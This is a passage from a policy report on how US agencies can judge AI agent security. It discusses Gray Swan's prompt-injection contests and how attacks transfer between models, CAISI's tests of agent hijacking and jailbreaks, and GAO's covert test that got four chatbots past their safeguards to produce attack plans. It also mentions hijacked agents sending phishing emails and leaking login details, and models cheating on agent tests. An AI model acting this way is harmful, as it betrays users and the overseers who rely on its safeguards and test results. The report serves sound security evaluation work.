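| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is below the prediction every time, and the gap is largest after many attempts. Large differences in how hard the scenarios are to attack would explain this. The formula is still a useful warning that small rates add up, but an agency that wants to know its risk after 100 attempts should test that many directly.

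Attempts can also be so similar that they hardly count as separate. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools. One found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and the other found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11 of 40.

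The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the larger collection contained more copies without covering many more weaknesses. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups, which is a reason to be careful with the contest's total of 8,648 successes. The organizers removed only identical attacks, so two that differed by a single character counted separately, and the number of different weaknesses is certainly lower than the total.

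### Attacks that work on more than one model

After the contest, the organizers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. They wanted to know whether an attack built for one model would transfer, meaning it would also work on another.

Many of the attacks succeeded. 53% of them worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5% worked on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are mostly much higher than in the contest itself because every attack in the set had already worked at least once. However, attacks didn't always work again on the model they had originally beaten. Because a model's outputs vary, a single trial is weak evidence of whether an attack works.

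How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first succeeded against. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on the most resistant models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that only very good attacks work on Opus, and very good attacks work on most models. Both may be true, and 44 attacks are too few to distinguish between them.

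The organizers also looked for near-identical attacks that worked in several scenarios. One contestant submitted the largest group, 63 attacks that told the agent it was inside a simulation with a special control panel. With small changes in wording, this approach worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A filter that recognized the wording might have stopped all 63, but it probably would not have stopped attacks based on a different idea.

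Transfer makes repeated attempts harder for an agency to notice. An attacker can buy access to a commercial model, practise on it in private for a week, and send the agency only the best attack. The agency's logs will then show one odd comment instead of a hundred, so limits on how many comments one person can submit would do little to stop this.

If a red team's attacks were developed on a weak model, their failure on a strong one shows very little about the strong model's security. Attacks that have beaten the strongest models are a better test of a cheaper one, and an agency should run some before it switches models to save money. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about an earlier contest, a Gray Swan co-founder went further, saying that an injection which works elsewhere "probably affects your agent deployment as well". That is a sensible assumption for a weak model but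 too strong for the most resistant ones, which withstood most transferred attacks.

### The first contest, and results from 2026

That earlier contest ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 60,000 times. Attacks succeeded against every model in every kind of scenario. Attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 27.1% for indirect attacks. Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 people from a pool of $171,800.

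The overall attack success rate in the autumn contest was 3.2%, about an eighth of the spring rate. The models probably did improve, but the two contests don't measure by how much, because the second used different models and scenarios and usually required contestants to hide the attack as well.

Gray Swan has held more rounds since. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the American AI company Reflection, lists one in the first quarter of 2026 and others in April, June, July and August. The resulting benchmark now has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed, and it replaced the one from the spring 2025 contest because Anthropic's models had come close to a perfect score on the older one.

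Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated July 24, reports the best published scores. After 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 2.6% against Mythos 5, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 5.5% against the older Opus 4.8. The Decoder reported that in a separate test of agents using a web browser, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic has since released newer models.

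This is real progress, but even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of ordinary attacks and no attack succeeded in any of them, the true success rate could still be about 2%. The 1,130 attacks are also a fixed set, whereas a person attacking Opus 5 would adapt to it.

Reflection's tests of its own model, Beam, show how much adaptation matters. Reflection first planted one fixed message in the material that each of 11 models read. With no added defence, the message succeeded against Beam 3.1% of the time on one of two benchmarks. That rate fell to 0.3% when Reflection added a short instruction telling the model to treat anything it retrieved as data and ignore commands in it. The same instruction cut the rate for another model, Inkling 1T, from 43.4% to 1.1%. It had almost no effect on how well most of the models did their ordinary work.

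Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario and change its approach each time. Few individual attempts succeeded, but the system eventually succeeded in most scenarios. An agency needs to know the success rate per attempt, the share of scenarios beaten, and how many attempts the attacker had, because the first figure alone would make Beam look secure and the second alone might make it look hopeless.

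In another public challenge, about 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an AI assistant set up by the developer Fernando Irarrázaval, trying to make it reveal a secret. Nobody succeeded. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 with a few lines of rules against obeying emails. When the same model operated a screen, attackers beat it 78.6% of the time after 200 attempts. According to VentureBeat, additional safeguards reduced that to 57.1%, and attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded. How easily a model can be hijacked can therefore depend heavily on the job it is doing. Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed these attacks closely, took the challenge as a sign that developers' efforts are working. He would still not use such a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

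Gray Swan's largest contest so far, with $300,000 in prizes, was due to release its last attack scenarios by November 2, 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) named Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection as sponsors. The contest could answer one objection to the earlier ones, because Reflection describes the targets as production "harnesses", the software companies actually use to connect a model to its tools. Reflection's November report gives no results from the contest.

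### What a contest shows about an agency's own system

The contest rates could be too high or too low for a particular agency. Several features of the late 2025 contest made the attackers' job easier than it would be in practice. They could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. Someone who comments on a proposed rule can't see the agency's instructions or the assistant's tools. The organizers also asked companies to switch off the filters that normally screen inputs and outputs, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning they can do before answering.

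Other features of the contest made attacks harder. Contestants controlled one passage in one document and the agent took only one turn, while a real attacker could submit ten comments that build on each other, or wait for the agent's reply and respond to it. The average success rate also includes many clumsy attempts, and a small number of skilled contestants accounted for much of the success. An average over beginners and experts can't be an upper bound on what an expert could do, although Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn.

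Prize money also influences what people attack. A contestant who earns more by finding more successes has a reason to move on from a difficult target, but a foreign intelligence service that wants one agency's files will keep trying. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people can now do this work because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. If good attackers become scarce, success rates in contests could fall even when the models are no safer.

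The scenarios were also simulations, and in many of them an AI model invented the tools' responses. Attacks succeeded least often in the coding scenarios, which the organizers had built from real transcripts. They suspect that realism explains some of the difference. If so, attack success rates for office tools might also fall in more realistic tests, although nobody has shown this yet.

A contest can't examine the agency's own system, including the permissions and monitoring that determine how much harm a hijacked assistant could do. An agency can reasonably use the results to choose between models, since the models' differences were large and mostly held up in the transfer tests. It should then hire people to attack the finished system, with its real tools, filters and permissions but with fake records, and ask for the result after 100 or more attempts, adapted to how the system responds.

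Agencies can also reduce the harm from a successful attack. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the decisions about which actions to take. In the comments example, the agency could let the assistant write a draft summary and nothing else. A hijacker could still distort the summary, but an official might catch this by reading a sample of the comments. If the assistant can also send email and open other files, the agency relies on the model to refuse every malicious instruction it reads, and every model in the 2025 contests failed to do that at least once.

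## Government testing of commercial models before agencies use them

It would save a lot of work if one expert office attacked each commercial model and shared the results with every agency. CAISI, one of the bodies that advised on the hijacking contest, is the closest thing the US government has to such an office. It has found serious weaknesses in commercial AI, but developers can refuse to work with it, and by November 2026 it had reportedly stopped publishing its research.

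### What CAISI is

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to their major new models before and after release. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more weight on competition with other countries. The Commerce Department told the center to lead assessments of security weaknesses in "adversaries' AI systems", including hidden backdoors, and to guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

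The office's name changed again in the autumn of 2026. President Trump signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The official name, as given on the office's NIST home page, is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The office published its best-known tests under its older name, CAISI.

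CAISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. It can test any model on public sale, and it can download open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run. To test an unreleased American model, or one with its safeguards switched off, it needs the developer's consent. Developers sometimes give it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) measured the abilities of two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model without the outer layer of safeguards, which is switched on in the public versions.

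The office is also small. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists seventeen tasks given to the office under the administration's AI Action Plan. In April 2026 the office's director lost the job within days of being hired. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as the office's acting director.

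CAISI formally reports to the director of NIST, but the White House seems to have taken a larger role in practice. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. Some critics fear the centre's findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the President could bring it more money and attention.

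There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result. But the White House wants agencies to adopt AI quickly, so its officials have a reason to dislike bad news about a popular product. An inspector general who found a fault in such a product would at least have a legal right to report it to Congress.

### The ChatGPT Agent test

In its best-known success, CAISI worked with OpenAI in 2025 to test ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The testers found two security vulnerabilities and combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

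The 3.2% success rate in the late 2025 hijacking contest was an average over all attempts. CAISI's much higher figure is for one attack that its testers had already worked out, so it doesn't measure how well other attacks would work.

The attack also depended on both the two software vulnerabilities and the hijacking of the model. Testers who only fed the model malicious text and recorded its replies could have missed the vulnerabilities, and testers who looked only for ordinary software flaws could have missed the hijacking. Repairing the vulnerabilities blocked this attack, but the model could still treat a stranger's text as an instruction.

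Every customer benefited from the repair, including any government office that used the product, and no agency had to pay for a test or understand one. This is the best argument for early, cooperative testing. The testing worked because OpenAI gave the testers access and acted on what they found, neither of which CAISI could have forced it to do.

### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI can test open-weight Chinese models without the developer's permission, and its most detailed public evaluations are of such models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, covers three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it built privately with universities and other agencies.

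For the hijacking tests, CAISI built agents on the models, gave them ordinary tasks and exposed them to malicious instructions in a simulated environment. Agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents using the leading American models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malicious software, and passed on users' login details.

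A buyer needs the underlying rates as well as the ratio. If attacks on the American models succeeded 0.5% of the time, a rate 12 times as high would be 6%, but if they succeeded 5% of the time, it would be 60%. An agency might accept a 6% rate for an assistant that only drafts text, but it should accept a 60% rate for almost no use.

CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get a model to ignore its safeguards. With a common technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This test matters less to most agencies than the hijacking test, because it measures whether the model will help a user do harm. A clerk in a benefits office is unlikely to ask for a computer virus, but the office receives letters from strangers every day, and those letters could contain instructions meant to hijack the model.

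The evaluation had an obvious political purpose. The AI Action Plan required CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". This political purpose is a reason to check the method carefully, but it is weak evidence that the numbers are wrong.

CAISI's later work offers some reassurance that its officials were not looking only for bad news about China. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and in July it reported on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released on June 16. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out and probably resisted hijacking better than the others.

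In the hijacking tests described in the GLM-5.2 report, the agent worked in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hid attacks in each of these places and gave the attacker four goals. The first test used 31 publicly available attacks. CAISI used one set of scenarios to pick the best attack for each combination of model, goal and hiding place, then measured the success rate on a separate set.

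The separate set matters because the best of 31 attacks often ranks first partly by luck. Suppose each attack works 10% of the time and the testers try each one in ten scenarios. If the results are independent, the chance that a given attack succeeds at least three times is about 7%. The chance that at least one of the 31 does so is 1 − 0.93^31, or about 90%. Testers who reported that attack's score would put its success rate at 30% or more when it was really 10%. Testing the top attack again on new scenarios removes this exaggeration.

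None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then ran an automated system that kept writing new attacks for each model, and recorded how the best attack improved with more tries. GLM-5.2 withstood more tries than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. An agency that had seen only the results of the public attacks might have concluded that nobody could hijack GLM-5.2. CAISI had already concluded from its early experiments on agent hijacking that testers need to adapt their attacks. However, the adaptive test of GLM-5.2 used only one goal and one hiding place, so a broader test could rank the models differently.

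CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but accessed the American ones through the companies' online services, with the normal safeguards on. It was therefore partly comparing a model alone with a model plus safeguards. That is fair for an agency that would download GLM-5.2 and run it without added safeguards, but a company that sold access to the model with its own filters might get better results.

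The evaluation also shows how much independent testing can add to what a vendor reports. Z.ai had published no results on hijacking. It had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

### USAi and the agreement of March 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) could share test results with agencies through USAi, a platform it launched in August 2025 so that federal staff could try chatbots, code generation and document summaries from several companies before buying anything. GSA offered it to all federal agencies at no charge. Agencies can compare models' strengths and limitations, and use dashboards to track performance and how much their staff use each tool.

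These measurements help an agency decide whether a model is useful, but they would not show whether a planted email could make the model send out a claimant's file. GSA's own tests also seem to focus on quality. Its officials told GAO that they run leading models through a "battery of performance tests", partly to judge whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. Cloud authorization is a separate process that covers the service hosting the model.

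On March 18, 2026, CAISI agreed to work with GSA on methods to evaluate "performance, security, and functionality" in agencies' actual work on USAi, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The two will also develop guidelines for assessing a system before deployment and tools for measuring it afterwards. GSA says CAISI will provide software and advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, help with hands-on testing, and work with GSA on checklists that other agencies can use.

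This would fill a gap, since most agencies could not design an adaptive hijacking test themselves. But more than eight months later, neither partner appears to have published a checklist, a method written for USAi or any test results from the agreement. The posts on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* deal with evaluation in general. One describes how models can cheat on tests of agents, which GSA's testers need to know because cheating makes a model look more capable than it is.

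GSA and CAISI may be sharing methods privately, which might benefit agencies already on USAi even if the methods aren't published. But outsiders can't judge whether those methods include serious attacks, and "security" in an agreement could mean anything from a weekend of testing with public attack prompts to months of work by skilled testers.

### Agencies that cannot judge what they buy

Agencies need people who can interpret even good test results, but such people are hard to find, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). GAO interviewed officials at five agencies and studied 13 AI purchases at four of them: Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA. It also read 44 contracts and agreements dating from 2018 to early 2025.

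All five agencies reported trouble getting access to technical experts such as data scientists and software engineers. At Veterans Affairs, the team buying a system to help process benefit claims struggled to decide how to score competing proposals. At CISA, officials buying a tool to detect unusual network activity had trouble getting data scientists and cybersecurity experts, and their work fell behind.

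A team without experts may also fail to ask for the right things in the contract. The Veterans Affairs officials said their department's standard security terms were out of date and did not adequately protect veterans' information. To save time, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a disaster-planning tool through an existing contract, and then could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, which came with a chatbot the agency had never asked for. An agency that hasn't defined what a chatbot is for will struggle to define what counts as a security failure.

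OMB's purchasing memo, M-25-22, encourages agencies to test a product before they sign a contract and periodically afterwards. For an independent evaluation, they should use data that the vendor can't see and that resembles what the system will process in use. However, officials at all five agencies said they had difficulty working out how to test AI. NIST officials told GAO that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist, because AI services vary so much.

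GAO also found that Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA did not systematically record what they learned from their purchases. FEMA noticed that a system for spotting disaster damage in aerial images had trouble telling different kinds of dwelling apart. Its staff told the vendor but kept no record of this, and FEMA continued with the vendor for another 12 months. Another FEMA office using the same contract might have had to find the problem again for itself.

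The evidence for the second finding, on lessons learned, is stronger than for the first. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate for the whole government, and officials who explain a delay have some reason to blame a staff shortage. For lessons learned, the auditors could check what they heard against the four agencies' AI policies, and they found that none required staff to record lessons.

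GAO recommended that each of the four agencies change its policy and send its lessons to a shared GSA website. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to finish by July 2026. If they follow through, one agency could reuse another's contract language or learn that a product had failed a test. Agencies would still need experts, because an official could follow a checklist and ask for an attack success rate without noticing that the vendor used the same five attacks every time.

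Officials in the military's Maven programme, which uses AI to find possible targets in images, gave small contracts to several vendors and tested their products before committing more money. This approach costs more at the start, and a small agency may not be able to run several trials, but it lets the buyer see how a product fails before depending on it.

### What GSA's contract clause adds

GSA is also using its contracts to get better evidence. It drafted an AI clause in March 2026, and the clause that took effect in October lets the government test products and requires vendors to report weakened safeguards.

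The duty to report changes matters because a vendor can update the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and test results from last month's version may reveal little about the one in use. The right to test is less useful to an agency that has nobody who can run the tests. If CAISI delivers the tools it promised for USAi, agencies could run them under the clause and would have some basis for challenging a vendor's own figures.

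### The June 2026 order and the end of publication

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on June 2, 2026. It provided for a voluntary framework under which the government can access the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

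The White House finished the framework in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a way to measure how well models can hack. Its text still appears to be secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released it, and The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to share information about it.

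The order also gave a central role to agencies other than CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA must build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, according to a letter to the White House from Budd (2026), a Republican senator. The three agencies also decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

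The classified tests measure how well a model could attack other people's computers. They are less useful than they might seem to an agency buying an office assistant, which needs to know whether outsiders could hijack it. A model too weak to break into any computer might still obey instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. Early access could let testers check for hijacking as well, but there is no public record that they do.

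Developers may also be under more pressure to participate than the word "voluntary" suggests. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were restored on July 1. Lawfare's analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. CAISI cannot compel developers to give it access, but after the June withdrawal they may hesitate to refuse.

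At about the same time, public reports became less frequent. Hsiao (2026) reported on June 10, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The GLM-5.2 report came out after that, so any ban either had exceptions or did not take effect immediately. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI still issues general guidance and is taking comments until February 22, 2027, on a NIST draft on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI.

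Budd praised the NSA's expertise and did not object to the classified work, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because researchers and businesses use its findings to avoid unsafe models. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

### Whether agencies can rely on tests they cannot read

An official choosing a model for a benefits office wants to know whether anyone independent has tried to hijack the current version, how hard they tried and what happened. For most American models, the US government has published no such information. A model with no published result may have passed, failed or never been tested, and developers can decline tests they expect to fail. The US government's fullest public evaluations deal mainly with Chinese models that few federal agencies are likely to buy, so the official has to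 find the results for American models in the comparisons.

The administration has real reasons to keep some of this secret, besides hiding working attacks from criminals. If a classified score for hacking ability were released, a foreign intelligence service could use it to identify the model most worth stealing. Benchmarks also become less useful once developers can train on them, and CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 suggest how much this might matter. Both tests in this table measure programming skill as the percentage of test cases that a model's code passed.

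| Model | Public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | CAISI's private test (PortBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |

GPT-5.5 led GLM-5.2 by about 6 percentage points on the public test and 36 on the private one. The two tests have different tasks, so prior exposure to the public questions may explain only part of why the gaps differ. Still, a buyer who relied on the public score would have thought the models almost equal.

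These reasons justify hiding the attacks and the test questions, but not hiding the results from agencies that might use the model. CAISI keeps its hijacking benchmark private, yet it published GLM-5.2's results and clearly explained its method without revealing a working attack. Secrecy about the ChatGPT Agent vulnerabilities made sense for one business day, until OpenAI had fixed them.

The need for speed is a weaker reason not to publish test results than it first appears, even though reports take time to write and developers replace their models often. CAISI dated its GLM-5.2 report July 8, about three weeks after the model's release, and the report's latest figure is from July 17. Veterans Affairs officials told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award, so a month's wait for a test report would hardly be the main delay.

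The hardest problem is keeping developers' cooperation. If CAISI published every failure, some developers might stop giving it early access, and it could not compel them to continue. Agencies would then lose repairs like the one to ChatGPT Agent, which may protect them more than any report would. If CAISI published nothing, it would avoid that risk, but every buyer would have to test the models from scratch.

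A reasonable compromise would be for CAISI to give the developer the results first, allow time for repairs, and then share them in confidence with every agency on USAi. The results should include the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of attempts and any weakness that remained. Because the government is a large customer, developers would have a strong reason to accept this if agencies preferred products with such results. A public summary could follow later and leave out anything that would help an attacker.

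Until something like this exists, an official who hears that the government has tested a model should ask the vendor for the same details. A vendor that received CAISI's findings can share them, and a refusal is a reason to consider its competitors.

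## GAO's covert test of four commercial chatbots

GAO normally audits government agencies, but in the spring of 2026 it tested four American AI products and published the results. Its investigators posed as members of the public and tried to get ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan an attack in the United States. All four resisted at first but later produced information that GAO judged usable. The test measured whether a user could misuse these public products to hurt other people. GAO did not attack any agency's system or try to steal data.

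Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO how malicious people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and the economy. GAO completed its report (GAO-27-108814) on October 16, 2026, and published it on November 18. Hassan expects to lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January and plans to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

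### How GAO ran the test

GAO identified the four most used generative AI platforms as of April 2026 from usage statistics. After talking to experts, it chose two scenarios: an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). This kept the investigators from giving a platform the scenario they expected it to fail. GAO also gave each platform a random letter from A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

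GAO tested each platform once. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The investigators opened ordinary consumer accounts under invented identities, posing as people who knew little about AI. They began with prepared prompts based on published work. These prompts failed on all four platforms, and the investigators then improvised. They planned to stop as soon as a platform gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Every platform gave them such information in less than 12 hours, though GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

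The investigators then checked the answers with experts and site visits, which few tests of chatbots do. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they consulted a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department and an official at an association of electric companies. They also visited suggested locations and found mistakes. One answer had the roads in the wrong place, and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets hard to see.

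GAO did not build a device and could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. According to Brinsa, GAO used "viable" to mean that someone could probably carry out a plan based on the platform's answers. Police, weather or bad luck could still stop the attack.

### What the safeguards did

GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, which denied requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators got past these safeguards with techniques that GAO calls common. All four platforms suggested a method and a location, and three also suggested some kind of timing.

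Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the safeguards "didn't work", while the written report puts more emphasis on the fact that they triggered first. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-made comparison of 11 outlets, found that news coverage divided over which point to lead with. Both descriptions are accurate, because in each test the platform detected something wrong at least once but still did not prevent the harm. A filter that detects danger but lets the conversation continue needs a different repair from one that never detects it.

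Some safeguards may have acted late. One company suspended the investigators' account after testing had ended. Parts of the chat history disappeared from two other platforms the next day, and GAO couldn't tell whether that was a safeguard or an error. A real attacker could have saved a copy by then. A late response can still help if the company reports the account to the police before the attacker acts. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. GAO stopped once it had the information, so its test can't show how often a referral would prevent an attack.

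### The companies' replies

GAO's report includes statements from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. All four companies said their products had improved since the test, and Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. The finding still stands for the versions GAO tested, but it is weaker evidence about the products people use now. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the test, so it is unclear whether the improvements would have stopped GAO's investigators. On October 30, about six months after the testing, OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT will say about violence and weapons.

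Walsh said that one company had discussed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with his team, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). By the company's count, its model gave harmless answers to about a third of the prompts, refused a third, and redirected the rest towards something less harmful. Walsh did not name the company. OpenAI said in its letter that it had reviewed a similar number of ChatGPT responses, 325, and judged that three of them (about 0.9%) fell short of its current policy.

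These counts may well be right, but they don't change the finding, because an attacker can keep the useful answers and ignore the rest. Suppose a plan depends on six pieces of information, and a user asks for each of them in 50 different ways. If the model refuses 294 times and answers six times, once for each piece, it has refused 98% of the requests and still provided everything the plan needs. Answers that look harmless individually can also be dangerous together, so a company that grades each answer separately may miss the danger.

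One possible defence is to monitor accounts for repeated refusals or redirections. If a model refused or redirected about 200 requests from one account in less than 12 working hours, the company had plenty of chances to notice the pattern and step in.

According to Mascaro, Anthropic accepted that a persistent tester who lies about the reason for a request can extract harmful material. It told GAO that it uses several layers of safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail. It also raised two objections.

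Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models. GAO's test design supports this objection, because GAO did not try the explosives scenario on two of the platforms or the grid scenario on the other two. The results therefore do not show that the four are equally safe or that one is worse than another. But GAO's main finding is about each platform separately, so it does not depend on the comparison.

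Its other objection was that it could not verify the findings. This one does bear on the main result, because the finding about each platform depends on GAO having judged that platform's answers correctly. GAO withheld its prompts and the most dangerous details, so the public can't verify the findings either. I still think the finding is probably sound, because outside experts reviewed the material, GAO's auditors have to document their evidence, and OpenAI's own review found three answers below its standard. ABC News also reported that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, which should allow at least some checking in private.

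### What one test per platform can prove

GAO said that its sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot. Each platform had one test, in which investigators had up to 24 working hours to succeed. Even a platform that would fail only 5% of such tests could have failed the one GAO ran, so a single failure is compatible with almost any failure rate.

The four results combined do not give a reliable estimate of how often any one platform would give way. If the tests were independent and every platform had the same chance *q* of giving way, the chance that all four would do so is *q*⁴. This is below 5% when *q* is less than about 0.47, so four out of four would be surprising if the true rate were much under a half. But the platforms came from different companies and faced different scenarios, so there is no good reason to think they had the same *q*. The tests may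 not have been independent either, because investigators may have learned from one how to do the next.

The investigators stopped at the first usable result, so GAO's test also can't show how many more a platform would have produced in the remaining time.

Ranking the platforms properly would require running both scenarios on each one repeatedly. Ten repeats would make 80 tests. At up to 12 hours each, they could take one investigator 960 working hours, or about half a year, not including the time experts would need to check the answers. The companies would probably have replaced some of the models by then.

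Anthropic explicitly assumes that individual safeguards will fail, and the other companies don't seem to claim that theirs always hold. GAO needed much less evidence to refute such a claim, because one counterexample is enough. The more useful result is that the investigators needed little effort. They used consumer accounts and well-known techniques, and had succeeded on each platform within a day and a half of work.

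Walsh concluded that the products "are not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them". The test supports that. Hassan went further and said that, without action by Congress, a malicious person will eventually use AI to carry out a major attack. She may be right, but that also depends on how many people want to carry one out, how many of them have the skill and nerve, and how often the police catch them first, none of which GAO's test measured.

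### What speed adds to old information

GAO says that the information the platforms gave "wasn't new", but that they could now assemble it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months.

This could matter even if every fact was already public. Someone who has to spend two months reading may lose interest, ask a suspicious question on a forum or buy something that attracts attention. A chatbot removes some of that delay. It can also pick out the relevant facts for someone who wouldn't have known what to look for, which is often the hard part.

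The evidence for how much time AI saved is weaker than the evidence that the platforms' safeguards failed. GAO timed its own investigators using AI, but the published accounts don't describe a comparison team doing the same work with a search engine and a library. The "weeks or months" figure therefore seems to rest on an informed judgement about how long the work would take without AI, and the true saving could be smaller. An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning similar people to work with or without AI, then having experts score the plans without knowing which group wrote them. NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift addresses this kind of question.

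The mistakes in the plans also reduce the time saved. GAO's investigators found the misplaced roads because they checked, and they had specialists to call. A lone attacker would also have to spend time checking or risk failure. Planning is only part of an attack. ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings. It also mentions users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with help from Anthropic's model. I suspect faster planning adds most to the danger of attacks that are already simple to carry out.

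### Misuse testing and tests of an agency's system

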